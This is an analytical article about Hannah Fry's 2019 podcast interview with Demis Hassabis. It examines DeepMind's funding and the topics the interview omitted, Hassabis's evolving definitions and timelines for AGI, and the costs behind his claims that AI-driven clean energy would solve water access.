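# Hannah Fry's 2019 interview with Demis Hassabis on DeepMind: The Podcast

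## The episode, its makers and DeepMind in 2019

DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis* (2019) is a 37-minute podcast episode in which the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry interviews Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and was its chief executive at the time. DeepMind is a London artificial intelligence (AI) research company that has belonged to Google since 2014. The episode was released on 17 September 2019 as the eighth and last of the first season of *DeepMind: The Podcast*. Fry spent most of the series with the company's scientists and engineers, but Hassabis is her only guest in the finale. They discuss his childhood chess, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system capable of a wide range of tasks, and the dangers of AI.

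Fildes and Christie (2019) explained in *Welcome to the DeepMind podcast*, on the company's site, that the series was for listeners who were curious about AI and might have no technical background. Hassabis accordingly uses no mathematics and illustrates his points with aeroplanes, batteries and drinking water.

### A commissioned programme

The credits in the transcript of DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis* include the line "Commissioned by DeepMind". The production company Whistledown made the series, and the page *DeepMind* on its site lists Google as the client. According to Fildes and Christie, Fry and DeepMind worked together for 12 months on choosing the topics. They also say that most of the interviewees are DeepMind staff, and call this a practical decision because it made recording easier.

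Hassabis counts the programme among DeepMind's efforts to educate the public. When Fry asks where the public fits in, he says that engaging people is "partly what things like this podcast series is about". So the episode is good evidence of what he wanted a general audience to hear in 2019. It is much weaker evidence on anything awkward for DeepMind, because the company commissioned the programme and helped to pick its subjects. The credits do not show who had the final say over the edit.

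### From chess to DeepMind

Fry introduces Hassabis as a north London boy who at 13 ranked second in the world at chess for his age. At 16 he was designing computer games, including *Theme Park*, in which the player runs an amusement park. He then studied computer science at Cambridge and earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London.

Hassabis's doctorate grew out of his work as a game designer. He would picture how a player would experience a game, change something in his head and picture it again, all before anyone programmed it. This felt to him much like vividly remembering something that had happened, and he suspected that one "simulation engine" in the brain served both purposes. He took the idea to Eleanor Maguire, an expert on the hippocampus, a part of the brain critical for memory. They found, he says, that people cannot really imagine vividly without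 the hippocampus either. DeepMind has been trying to build memory and imagination into its systems ever since.

Hassabis presents all this as a plan. He had long wanted to start a company like DeepMind, and worked backwards to the skills he would need. Careers often look more planned in hindsight, and he partly concedes this when he says of his subjects and his plan that "it's hard to say which way round it is".

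The interview includes some technical terms with little or no explanation. A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from the layer before, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. Training adjusts those weights a little at a time, over many examples, until the output is good. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, it is hard to say how a trained network arrives at an answer.

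Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a reward when things turn out well, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to it. In a board game, the reward can depend only on the final result.

AlphaGo, the program that made DeepMind famous, combined the two to play the board game Go. Its networks proposed promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. It learned first from the games of strong human players and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without human games. It started with only the rules and played against itself, using the same method for all three. Because the method is so general, Hassabis can talk later in the interview about using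 something like AlphaZero to design a battery.

### The hybrid company and its investors

Fry remarks that start-ups normally have customers and products, whereas DeepMind looks more like a start-up research facility. Hassabis agrees. He wanted to combine the focus and pace of a Silicon Valley company with the long-term questions of a university, and having worked in both, he saw no reason why they should be incompatible. As evidence that the combination works, he cites DeepMind's papers in *Nature* and *Science*, by which any academic laboratory would measure itself, and AlphaGo, which took more engineering than he thinks a small academic group could have managed.

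Hassabis says raising money for this in 2010 was "incredibly tough". DeepMind had no product in mind, only the promise of a general technology that would have many uses as it became more powerful. Investors told people with such plans to go back to academia for ten years and return when the technology worked. European venture capitalists, he says, wanted ten times their money within three to five years, when a research company has barely started. He needed someone who would wait 10 or even 20 years for a return of a thousand times. The annual returns are closer than those multiples suggest, since tenfold in five years is growth of about 58% a year and a thousandfold in 20 years is about 41%. He was really asking for patience and a willingness to lose everything, and he looked for both among self-made billionaires in California.

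The founders knew nobody there. They spent most of a year preparing to meet one investor, whom Hassabis never names. They got invited to a conference he sponsored and to the party afterwards, where hundreds of people were hoping to pitch to him. Hassabis decided to talk about chess instead, because the investor had been a strong junior player. He said chess is great because of the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same (usually three points each) but move in completely different ways. The investor stopped to think, and invited them back the next day for half an hour. Fry remarks that getting money from billionaires is therefore really simple.

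Google bought DeepMind four years after its founding, for £400 million according to Turner and Bergen's *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (2019). Near the end of the episode, Hassabis says he is a scientist first and an entrepreneur second, and that he sold because it would speed up the science. Google then became the patient investor. DeepMind's losses rose 55% in 2018 to £470 million, more than Google had paid for the company, according to Sifted's *Alarm bells ring after Mustafa Suleyman placed on leave* (2019), which took the figure from the *Financial Times*. Sifted also reported that Google was increasingly looking for ways to earn money from the research. None of this comes up in the interview, where the sale appears only as a help to the mission.

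### What Fry asked and what she left out

Fry is friendly but presses Hassabis for answers. When he mentions that he keeps a list of scientific problems whose solution would unlock many others, she tells him to hand it over, and when he laughs and says he can't, she asks for some of it. He names clean energy and, following from that, clean water, and she asks where DeepMind would fit in. She suggests that a careful laboratory can do nothing about bad actors who would use published methods to do harm, and he responds with his longest answer on safety. She also asks whether DeepMind needs the public's trust or could manage without it, and he says the public's involvement is "really critical".

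Mostly, though, Fry asks once and moves on. After Hassabis's long answer about bad actors, she next asks whether other companies are following DeepMind's lead on ethics, which is an easy question for a chief executive.

Fry leaves out three subjects. She asks how Hassabis would know that he had built AGI, but not when he expects to build it. She does not ask who controls DeepMind now that Google owns it, although the company spent years seeking more independence from Google in talks that eventually failed. She also does not mention the patient records.

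This last omission is the hardest to excuse. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS), gave DeepMind the health records of 1.6 million patients in connection with Streams, an app to warn doctors of acute kidney injury. The patients did not know and had no chance to opt out, according to *Google DeepMind and class action lawsuit*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. In July 2017 the ICO ruled against the trust, not DeepMind, in *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust* (2017), but DeepMind accepted a share of the blame. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, wrote on its behalf that it had underestimated the rules around patient data and had not thought of its work as accountable to patients and the public: "We got that wrong". A listener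 who heard Hassabis call for public engagement would have wanted to know about this.

Mustafa Suleyman, who had founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg, was one of the two people who signed that admission. He ran the company's applied division and had built up its health team. On 21 August 2019, with the podcast already under way, Turner and Bergen reported that DeepMind had placed him on leave after controversy over some of his projects. A spokeswoman said that he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years". Digital Health's *Google DeepMind co-founder placed on leave ‘until end of the year’* (2019) reported that the company called the decision mutual and expected him back by the end of the year. Instead, on 5 December, Hassabis announced in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019) that Suleyman was leaving for a post at Google.

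His health team was also moving to Google. DeepMind had announced the move in November 2018, and DeepMind (2019) confirmed it on 18 September, the day after the Hassabis episode came out. Two days later Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) reported that five NHS trusts had transferred their data agreements to Google.

Suleyman comes up only twice in the interview, in Fry's introduction and when Hassabis recalls that none of the founders knew anyone in California. The timing may explain this. DeepMind gives no recording date, and the best clue is Hassabis's remark that a series of public events with the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, took place "last year". Those events were in 2018, so he was speaking in 2019, quite possibly before August. In that case Fry could not have asked about Suleyman's leave. But the timing does not explain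 why she didn't ask about the patient records or the health team's move, which were both public before 2019 began.

Fry closes by saying that she is normally sceptical and rolls her eyes at futurists, but that after 12 months of "hanging around" at DeepMind she will join Hassabis in being optimistic. She may well have meant it, but she had also spent those months helping the company plan the series, so her change of heart counts for less than an outsider's would.

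### Publicity, reception and the transcript

DeepMind advertised the episode as explaining, among other things, "why AI keeps him up at night". In the interview, Hassabis says "I can barely sleep because I'm just fascinated and also troubled". He is troubled by questions nobody can answer: how the universe began, what consciousness is, and what life means. AI is his way of trying to answer them. He also discusses the risks of AI, but he never says that he loses sleep over them.

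There is little published reaction to the interview. The fullest independent review of the series is AMS's *Diving into the DeepMind podcast*, a post by the mathematician Vanessa Rivera-Quiñones on an American Mathematical Society blog. She liked the series, especially its analogies, and summarised her three favourite episodes, but she only listed the title of the Hassabis interview. Most of the other praise comes from DeepMind, which called the podcast "chart-topping" in a press release for its second season. The podcast won a prize in 2022, the year of that season, in a category for branded podcasts (Lovie Awards, *Best Branded Podcast or Segment*, 2022). Fry interviewed Hassabis again to close the second season, in March 2022.

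The transcript of the 2019 episode has mistakes, so quotations are best checked against the audio where possible. Some mistakes are harmless, such as "water salivation" where Fry must have said "desalination", and "Ian" for the novelist Iain Banks. Others affect the meaning. Fry's question to Hassabis about public trust appears as "do you need to be on board at all", and the reader has to guess that she meant the public and not him.

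### Hassabis's post since August 2026

Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory, which became Google DeepMind in 2023 when Google merged it with its other main AI research group. On 5 August 2026 Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while continuing to lead its drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time for the big picture. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the change came when Google's next flagship model was months late and several senior researchers had left for rivals. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over day-to-day control. In 2019 he was DeepMind's director of research and gave Fry her tour of the headquarters in the podcast's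 seventh episode.

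## What Hassabis meant by artificial general intelligence

In August 2026, Hassabis told staff that AGI was close at hand. He had defined the term for Fry seven years earlier, when she asked him exactly what it meant. In DeepMind's transcript, he first says that there is no agreed definition, but that he and Legg think of AGI as "a system that is capable of a wide range of tasks". Human-level AGI would handle more or less "the full spectrum of cognitive tasks" that people can do, at least as well as they do. He calls this one reasonable definition.

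### Generality and human level

Generality is how many different things a single system can do, and human level is how well it does them. Hassabis has an example of the difference from his student days, when the chess computer Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov. In an interview at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he said Kasparov impressed him more than the machine. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Kasparov could compete with it on an equal footing and also speak five languages, do politics and drive a car.

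A system could also be general but mediocre. Under the 2019 wording, it would still count as AGI, though not human-level AGI, and chatbots would have qualified years ago. Hassabis is very unlikely to have meant this, and when he has since talked about reaching AGI, he has meant the human-level kind.

Even human level is vague, because he doesn't say which humans set the standard. An AI that did everything as well as an average adult would be worse at medicine than any doctor. His phrase "as good as humans are able to do" seems to point to the best people in each field, but he was speaking spontaneously, so it would be unwise to read much into his wording. The word "cognitive" seems to exclude physical tasks, but physical work such as plumbing also takes a lot of thought. "Can do" might mean reliably or only occasionally.

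In late 2025 Fry interviewed Hassabis again for Google DeepMind's podcast and asked why AI models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make basic mistakes in school mathematics. He replied that an AGI should be consistent across all tasks, whereas the models of the time were "jagged intelligences", at PhD level in some things and below high school level in others. He also wanted AGI to keep learning once in use, as people do. He had mentioned neither requirement in 2019.

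Hassabis's position on physical tasks has changed only partly. He says AGI needs to understand the physical world, but he doesn't say that it needs hands. He told Fry in the same interview that people learn much of what they know about space and movement by experience, because it is hard to put into words. A few months earlier, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he had said that a true AGI would need a "world model", meaning a working grasp of how things in the world move and behave.

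### Signposts in place of a test

Fry also asked how Hassabis would know when he was done. He called that a philosophical issue and listed some moments he was waiting for. The biggest was an AI system making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, which would show "some kind of true creativity". He would also look for natural conversation and the ability to learn abstract concepts. He said "we're nowhere near" these abilities yet. They would be signposts on the way, but he never said that a system with all of them would be AGI.

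Hassabis did propose a test to Fridman in July 2025. The system would first attempt tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that people can do. Then a few hundred of the world's top experts would spend a month or two with it, each looking for an obvious flaw in their own subject. If they found none, he would be fairly confident that the system was fully general. Fridman objected that experts would soon take the system's strengths for granted and focus on its weaknesses, and that people have obvious limits too. He had a point, because no human being could satisfy a few hundred experts in a few hundred subjects. The test compares one machine with the best people in all those subjects at once, which is a standard far above human level in the ordinary sense.

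### The brain as an existence proof

Hassabis bases his argument that AGI is possible on the brain, which he calls "the only existence proof we have in the universe" that intelligence is possible. He says it would be crazy to ignore it. He uses neuroscience to suggest new algorithms and to help judge the ones engineers already have, a use he calls validation.

His example of validation is reinforcement learning, which came from engineering. In the 1990s researchers discovered that the brain does something similar. Some brain cells that release dopamine respond to the gap between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, and many reinforcement learning programs learn from the same kind of gap. Hassabis reasonably concludes that the method "could plausibly be a component part" of an AI system. But within a few sentences he makes a stronger claim. He says that if the method fails at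 first, it is worth pushing harder, because "eventually this must work".

That doesn't follow. The brain shows only that reinforcement learning works when combined with senses, a body, and wiring that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Reinforcement learning might do very little without them.

Hassabis's plan for using the brain further weakens his appeal to it as an existence proof. He rejects the school of thought that would "slavishly copy the brain" neuron by neuron. He prefers what he calls a systems neuroscience approach, which borrows the brain's algorithms and overall architecture but not the details of how cells carry them out. He argues that silicon and living tissue have different strengths and weaknesses, so there is no reason to expect the same details in both. This is sensible engineering, but the existence proof is strongest for an exact copy and weakens with every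 detail the engineer leaves out, since nobody knows in advance which details matter.

"Eventually" could also be a long time. Hassabis described at Stanford how DeepMind, in its early work on Atari games, tried to get a program to play *Pong* from only the 20,000 or so pixels on the screen. For months (he remembers six, though it may have been two), it lost every game 21–0. The money was running out, and he wondered whether they were 10 or 20 years too early. Then the program won a point, and before long it was winning games. The brain would have been just as good a reason to carry on if success had been 20 years away, but DeepMind would have gone bankrupt first.

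The existence proof is much better as an argument that AGI is possible in principle. It assumes that a computer can do whatever the brain does, as Hassabis acknowledged to Fry in 2025. The physicist Roger Penrose believes that there are quantum effects in the brain, and Hassabis said that if Penrose is right, ordinary computers will never have them. Hassabis guesses that a computer could model everything in the universe, and he works on that basis "until physics shows me otherwise".

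### The hippocampus studies

Hassabis's doctoral research is a fair test of how much an AI designer can learn from the brain. He presented its main finding, that vivid imagination requires the hippocampus, to Fry as established.

The finding goes back to a 2007 study in which Hassabis, Maguire and colleagues asked patients with amnesia and hippocampal damage to imagine a scene and describe it in detail. One prompt, given in the 2014 review *From memory to prospection*, was to imagine lying on a white sandy beach in a beautiful tropical bay. Healthy volunteers could describe a whole scene, while some of the patients could describe only the sky. According to the 2011 paper *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*, the patients mainly struggled to fit the pieces into one coherent space. This led to the theory that remembering, imagining and navigating all depend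 on "scene construction". A rival theory is that people imagine the future by recombining details of past experiences.

Squire and colleagues published contrary findings in 2010, and a response followed. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis also discussed an awkward case in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (2010). The patient, known as P01, had lost half the volume of both hippocampi and had dense amnesia, but had no trouble imagining things. The researchers then found a second such patient, Jon, whose amnesia dated from early in life. Scans of both men showed activity in what was left of the hippocampus, so half the normal volume may be enough. Published accounts also differ on HC, the patient in the 2011 paper. That paper's title says that she can construct future scenarios, but the 2014 review cites a case study in which she could not.

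Some kinds of imagination seem to survive hippocampal damage. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) asked patients to think about how events might have gone differently, and the patients did about as well as healthy people, with only a subtle difference. The 2022 review *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* describes severe impairments in many patients, but concludes only that these "raise the possibility" that memory and imagination both depend on the hippocampus.

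Hassabis's claim is therefore probably right for many patients whose brains were damaged in adulthood, but too strong as he put it to Fry. Even if it were true without exception, an engineer would learn from it only that memory and imagination share some mechanisms. To build those mechanisms, the engineer would need to know which theory is right, because a program that constructs coherent spaces differs from one that recombines old episodes.

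### What language models did to the plan

Most of the progress after 2019 came from language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text. They use the transformer, a 2017 design in which the network calculates how much each word in a passage matters to the others. The design came from engineering rather than neuroscience. At Stanford, Hassabis called the transformer's success with language "probably the only surprise" he had had on the scientific side in 15 years. He was surprised that a system could learn language from the internet without acting in the world, through either a robot or a simulation.

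He had the same surprise about physics. He told Fridman that five or ten years earlier he would have expected an AI to need some way of acting on the world to learn that a glass pushed off a table may shatter, as theories in neuroscience suggested. Yet video models learned a good deal of intuitive physics just by watching. Neuroscience had misled him on this question, or at least suggested a harder approach than necessary.

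The brain-inspired route has still been useful, though. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models with feedback from human testers, and Hassabis suspects that this feedback gives the models some of their grounding in reality. He also thinks AGI will probably need new ideas as well as larger models, and the missing abilities he listed for Fry in 2025, such as planning and continual learning, are ones that brains have. He still bases his requirements for AGI on the brain, although the biggest advance towards meeting them came from elsewhere.

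### The signposts by December 2026

AI reached natural conversation first. ChatGPT came out a little over three years after Hassabis said that such abilities were nowhere near, and by late 2025 Fry was asking him about people who talk to chatbots so much that they spiral into radical beliefs. He still didn't think AGI had arrived, so natural conversation was a more distant sign of it than he had probably supposed.

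The Nobel signpost is harder to judge. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. But Hassabis had been interested in the problem since he was an undergraduate, his team decided what would count as success, and AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over 50 years. He calls it a "specialized hybrid system". People made the prize-winning discovery that a program could predict these shapes, and the program then predicted about 200 million of them. Hassabis doesn't seem to count AlphaFold either, since he told Fridman in July 2025, after winning the prize, that AI still lacked true invention.

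The mathematical results of 2026 are a better candidate. In May an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. By July, as the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026), an OpenAI model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, open for about half a century, in three pages, and Anthropic's Fable 5 had helped a mathematician find a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. In September OpenAI reported that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The company published a computer-checked proof, though many mathematicians criticised the announcement. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but solving a Millennium problem is surely an achievement on that level.

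Not everyone accepts such results as scientific discoveries by a machine. The sociologist Harry Collins argues that computers do well in closed spaces, where the rules are fixed or somebody has already cleaned the data. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he gives the example of BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. It found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws. He says that deciding what counts as data takes a scientist working among other scientists.

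Zahavy (2026), from Hassabis's own laboratory, raises a similar doubt in *LLMs can’t jump*. He separates deduction, which draws out what follows from given premises, from abduction, which comes up with a new explanation. He expected language models to become good at proofs, but called them "structurally incapable" of the leap to new premises. The 2026 proofs don't refute him, since people had posed the problems, but they do count somewhat against his view. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan regards the Erdős result as real conceptual progress, because the AI introduced small new abstractions and did not just search by brute force.

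Collins and Zahavy may both be right about what is missing, but Hassabis's 2019 signpost did not require it. He wanted a new discovery of Nobel quality and "true creativity in some sense", and many Nobel laureates answered questions that others had posed. AI has passed that signpost in mathematics. AlphaFold comes closest in the natural sciences, but it falls short because people did the inventing.

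Abstract concepts are the vaguest of the three signposts, since Hassabis named no concept and no level of difficulty. An AI can't prove theorems of this kind without handling abstractions, and Mullainathan credits one AI with making its own. A specialised model, however, failed to draw an abstract law out of raw observations. Mullainathan and his colleagues trained it on orbits and gave it several imaginary solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it came up with a different, wrong law for each. Because the model was specialised, its failure is weak evidence about the systems that are proving theorems. On any ordinary reading, AI has reached this signpost too.

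### The Einstein test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed a stricter standard. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggested training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said.

This test is clearer than anything Hassabis told Fry in 2019, because a system either produces the theory or it doesn't. It is also much harder, since he used to treat a Nobel-level discovery as a step towards AGI, and now AGI itself requires a discovery that few Nobel laureates could have made. Hassabis can reply that his standard has always been whatever the human brain can do, and that this includes what Einstein's brain did. That would finally settle which humans set the standard. But a machine could pass the test while being useless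 at everything except physics, which makes it an odd test of generality. When Hassabis described the idea to Fridman in 2025, he wanted several such feats in different fields, and consistency as well.

The details also keep changing. Hassabis gave Fridman a version in which the cut-off was 1900 and the AI had to find both special and general relativity. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, reports a version with a cut-off of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers as the target. The cut-off matters because Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he realised that a person in a closed lift could not tell gravity from acceleration, which became the starting point for general relativity. An AI trained on everything up to 1911 would already have both ideas in its training data, so it would not have to make one of the leaps that Zahavy thinks a language model could not make.

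Some researchers have already tried this. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarises a report in *Nature* on models trained only on old texts. Michael Hla trained one on material from before 1900 and gave it clues, including the lift. One of its answers about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without following the ideas. Nick Levine and colleagues used a cut-off of 1930, but their model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, so later material had leaked in. Far less text survives from before 1900 than a leading model is trained on, so these failures are weak evidence of what a leading model could do with the same physics, though they do suggest that a clean test will be hard to run.

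### From no date to two or three years

Hassabis gave no date for AGI in 2019. In July 2025 he told Fridman there was about a 50% chance of it by 2030, and later that year he told Fry it was "5 to 10 years" away. At Stanford in 2026 he said 2030, plus or minus a year. By October his estimate was two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026), which reported on a *Wall Street Journal* profile. Hassabis said he was "updating nearer and nearer."

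Two to three years from October 2026 is late 2028 to late 2029, roughly a year earlier than his estimate at Stanford, even though his standard for AGI had become stricter. If he still holds to the Einstein test, he expects that by the end of 2029 an AI will be able to work out general relativity from the physics of 1911.

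## The argument that AI would solve other problems

Hassabis valued AGI for what people could do with it. In the Stanford interview that McDowell published, Hassabis recalled that DeepMind's 2010 business plan was to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else". On the podcast, Fry asks him what that means, and whether DeepMind wants to deal with all the world's problems itself.

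Hassabis has a working list of one to two dozen scientific problems, which he calls root node problems, and he thinks that solving all of them would transform society. DeepMind would supply key discoveries, such as a material for a better battery, and leave other people to build the power stations and water plants. The company is small and intends to stay small, so it has to choose what to work on.

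Hassabis also says that "whatever your question, the answer is AI", though he admits this is a little flippant. He reasons that human intelligence took us from hunting and gathering to Manhattan and the 747, so with AGI to help us, almost anything the laws of physics allow might be possible. But the hunter-gatherers of 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as the engineers who designed the 747. They lacked the knowledge, tools and trade that people built up in between. His example suggests that intelligence can take a very long time to produce such results when these are missing.

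### Root node problems

Hassabis explains the term "root node problem" in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He pictures all knowledge as a tree, and solving a root node problem opens up new branches of research. A cure for one disease might save millions of lives, but it would not solve a root node problem if it left every other disease as hard to cure as before. Predicting the shapes of proteins, which AlphaFold did, helps with many diseases at once. Hassabis said at Stanford that three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold. Some of them work on neglected tropical diseases, and they can now start designing drugs without first spending years working out a protein's shape.

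Hassabis uses three tests to decide whether a problem suits today's AI. It should involve searching a huge number of combinations, there should be enough data (or a good enough simulator) to learn from, and there should be a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein folding passes all three. But the problems that pass these tests aren't necessarily the ones that hold everything else back. For example, a breakthrough in energy will solve the water problem only if a lack of energy is what keeps people from getting water.

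Hassabis tells Fry that desalination already works but uses too much energy for poor countries to afford, so cheap clean energy would solve the problem of access to water "almost straight away".

### What free electricity would do for water

Most modern desalination plants use reverse osmosis, in which pumps force seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt. Large plants need 2.5 to 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per cubic metre of water, according to *Desalination and salt production (liquid salt)*, a chapter by Ambulkar, Campbell and colleagues in the United Nations' assessment of the oceans. The International Energy Agency's *Wired for water* gives a range of 2.5 to 6 kWh.

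A desalination plant that uses 3 kWh per cubic metre of water, at $0.10 per kWh, spends $0.30 per cubic metre on electricity. *The Role of Reverse Osmosis as an Essential Desalination Technology* (Casañas Gonzalez, García Molina and colleagues, 2026) puts the total cost at around $0.50 per cubic metre for the cheaper plants, which would make electricity 60% of it. The paper itself gives 45–55%, presumably because big plants pay less than $0.10 per kWh. Either way, free electricity would save 25 to 30 cents per cubic metre and leave 20 to 25 cents of other costs.

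Parts of their article seem to be years old, and its authors include staff of a company that makes the membranes. But recent Saudi prices are similar. Menon, writing for the business news service Zawya, reported a winning bid of $0.48 per cubic metre for two new plants at Jubail on the Gulf coast. Another Jubail plant uses 2.8 kWh and charges $0.41 per cubic metre, according to PIF, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, which doesn't say whether the price includes electricity.

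A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so someone who uses 50 litres a day needs about 18 cubic metres a year, which would cost about $9 at the plant. Free electricity would save that person about $5 a year. That is worth having, but $5 a year seems unlikely to be the main thing keeping poor communities from clean water.

The rest of the cost is for building and running the plant and disposing of the brine, which is about twice as salty as the sea. Ambulkar and colleagues put brine disposal at 5–33% of the total. Transporting the water adds a further cost. Palanisamy, also for Zawya, gives the cost per cubic metre for three Saudi pipelines, which comes to about $0.34 for 150 km, $0.70 for 859 km and $0.96 for 587 km. The 587 km pipeline starts at Jubail, so moving the water inland from there costs about twice as much as desalinating it. Free electricity would reduce the cost of pumping, but not the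 cost of nearly 600 km of pipe.

Most people live more than 100 km from the sea, and only about 2.4 billion live closer. Many of those without clean water have plenty of fresh water nearby. UNICEF's *Fast facts* (2025) reports that 2.1 billion people lack safely managed drinking water, meaning water that is on the premises, available when needed and free from contamination. Of these, 106 million drink straight from rivers, lakes and other surface sources. They need treatment works and pipes. Treating fresh water takes only about 0.3 kWh per cubic metre, or three cents' worth of electricity, so free power would barely reduce the cost of supplying it.

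Poor countries also pay more to borrow. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, finds that in many markets the cost of capital now limits renewable power more than the technology does. The cost of capital would also limit a desalination plant with free electricity, since most of the remaining cost would be construction.

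Hassabis's claim holds up best for dry coastal cities that already have working pipes and can borrow cheaply. Cheap desalinated water may matter even more to farmers, who account for about 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Even at today's energy prices, desalination is spreading beyond the rich countries he had in mind. Morocco plans to get 60% of its drinking water from desalination by 2030, up from 25% in 2025. Hassabis could reply that cheap energy would also make steel, pipes and construction cheaper, and poor countries richer, but that would take decades, and he said "almost straight away".

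### The battery and the solar panel

Hassabis gives Fry two examples of what DeepMind might invent. One is a battery that is 50% more efficient, costs a tenth as much and lasts ten times longer. Lithium-ion batteries already return about 90% of the electricity used to charge them, so by "efficient" he probably meant that the new battery would store more energy for its weight.

Hassabis's target of a tenth of the price was less wild than it sounds. According to BloombergNEF's *Battery Pack Prices Fall As Market Ramps Up* (2019), the average pack cost $156 per kWh that year, 87% less than in 2010. A tenth of that is about $16, so he was asking for little more than a repeat of the previous decade's fall. Prices haven't fallen that far yet. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) gives an average of $108, and $70 for packs that store power for the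 grid. It attributes the latest fall to too many factories, fierce competition and a switch to a cheaper chemistry. It doesn't mention AI, which may have helped somewhere in the research but isn't what made batteries cheap.

His other example is a solar material "twice as efficient at converting heat energy into electrical energy". (Solar cells convert light, so this was a slip.) Mainstream silicon cells average 22–24%, according to PV Tech's *Oxford PV posts 28.6% efficiency on commercial perovskite-silicon tandem cell*, so doubling that means 44–48%. A cell with a single light-absorbing layer can't reach that. It can convert at most 33.7% of sunlight, because some of the light has too little energy to free an electron and the rest has more than the cell can use. Adding a layer of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs a different part of the spectrum, raises the limit to about 43%. LONGi (2026),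 a Chinese manufacturer, announced a record of 35.5% for such a cell in July. Whole panels are less efficient, and PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* gives 31.4% for the company's best. Cells with more layers can be more efficient, but they are so expensive that they are mostly used on satellites.

Clean power became cheap without this invention. Dardour and colleagues estimate that new solar power cost 4.4 cents per kWh in 2025, 89% less than in 2010. More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened that year produced power for less than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. Round-the-clock solar power with batteries still costs up to 8.5 cents per kWh at the best sites, so a better battery would help. But the problem Hassabis calls a root node is already being solved, mostly through manufacturing.

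### Materials, fusion and drugs

DeepMind later worked on materials and fusion, two of the fields he named to Fry. In 2023 it published GNoME, a neural network that predicts which crystals would be stable, and a list of about 380,000 promising candidates. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Stability is the easy part for an AI because it gives the AI a clear quantity to minimise. A good battery material also has to conduct, survive thousands of charges and be cheap to make.

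DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a reinforcement learning system to control the magnets that hold hot plasma in place inside a real experimental fusion reactor, and published the results in 2022. This was an achievement in control engineering, but the reactor doesn't generate power, and a commercial one would also need materials that can withstand years of bombardment by neutrons.

Hassabis has put most of his own effort into drug discovery. Isomorphic Labs, which split off from DeepMind in 2021, aims to cut the time it takes to discover a drug from years to months. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), published in October, the company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and planned to apply for its first clinical trial and begin testing in people by the end of the year. So five years after it started, it had not yet given a drug to a patient, even though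 a root node problem had been solved.

That isn't a failure, since new drugs normally take longer. But human trials take years, and most drugs that enter them fail, often for reasons unrelated to a protein's shape. Hassabis seems well aware of the gap. He said at Stanford that there ought to be 20 AlphaFolds by now, and that the industry should stop talking about curing cancer and "actually cure cancer".

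### The argument for optimism

Near the end of the interview, Fry asks whether he is optimistic about the future. He says he is, but only because AI is coming. His argument goes like this:

1. Climate change, unsustainable use of resources and inequality will get worse in the next few years.
2. Solving them will take an exponential improvement either in human behaviour or in technology.
3. Behaviour isn't improving. Politics is going the wrong way, and countries can't get their act together on climate.
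4. AI can supply the technology, if people build it in the right way and deploy it for everyone's benefit.
5. So society should "double down on a technical solution".

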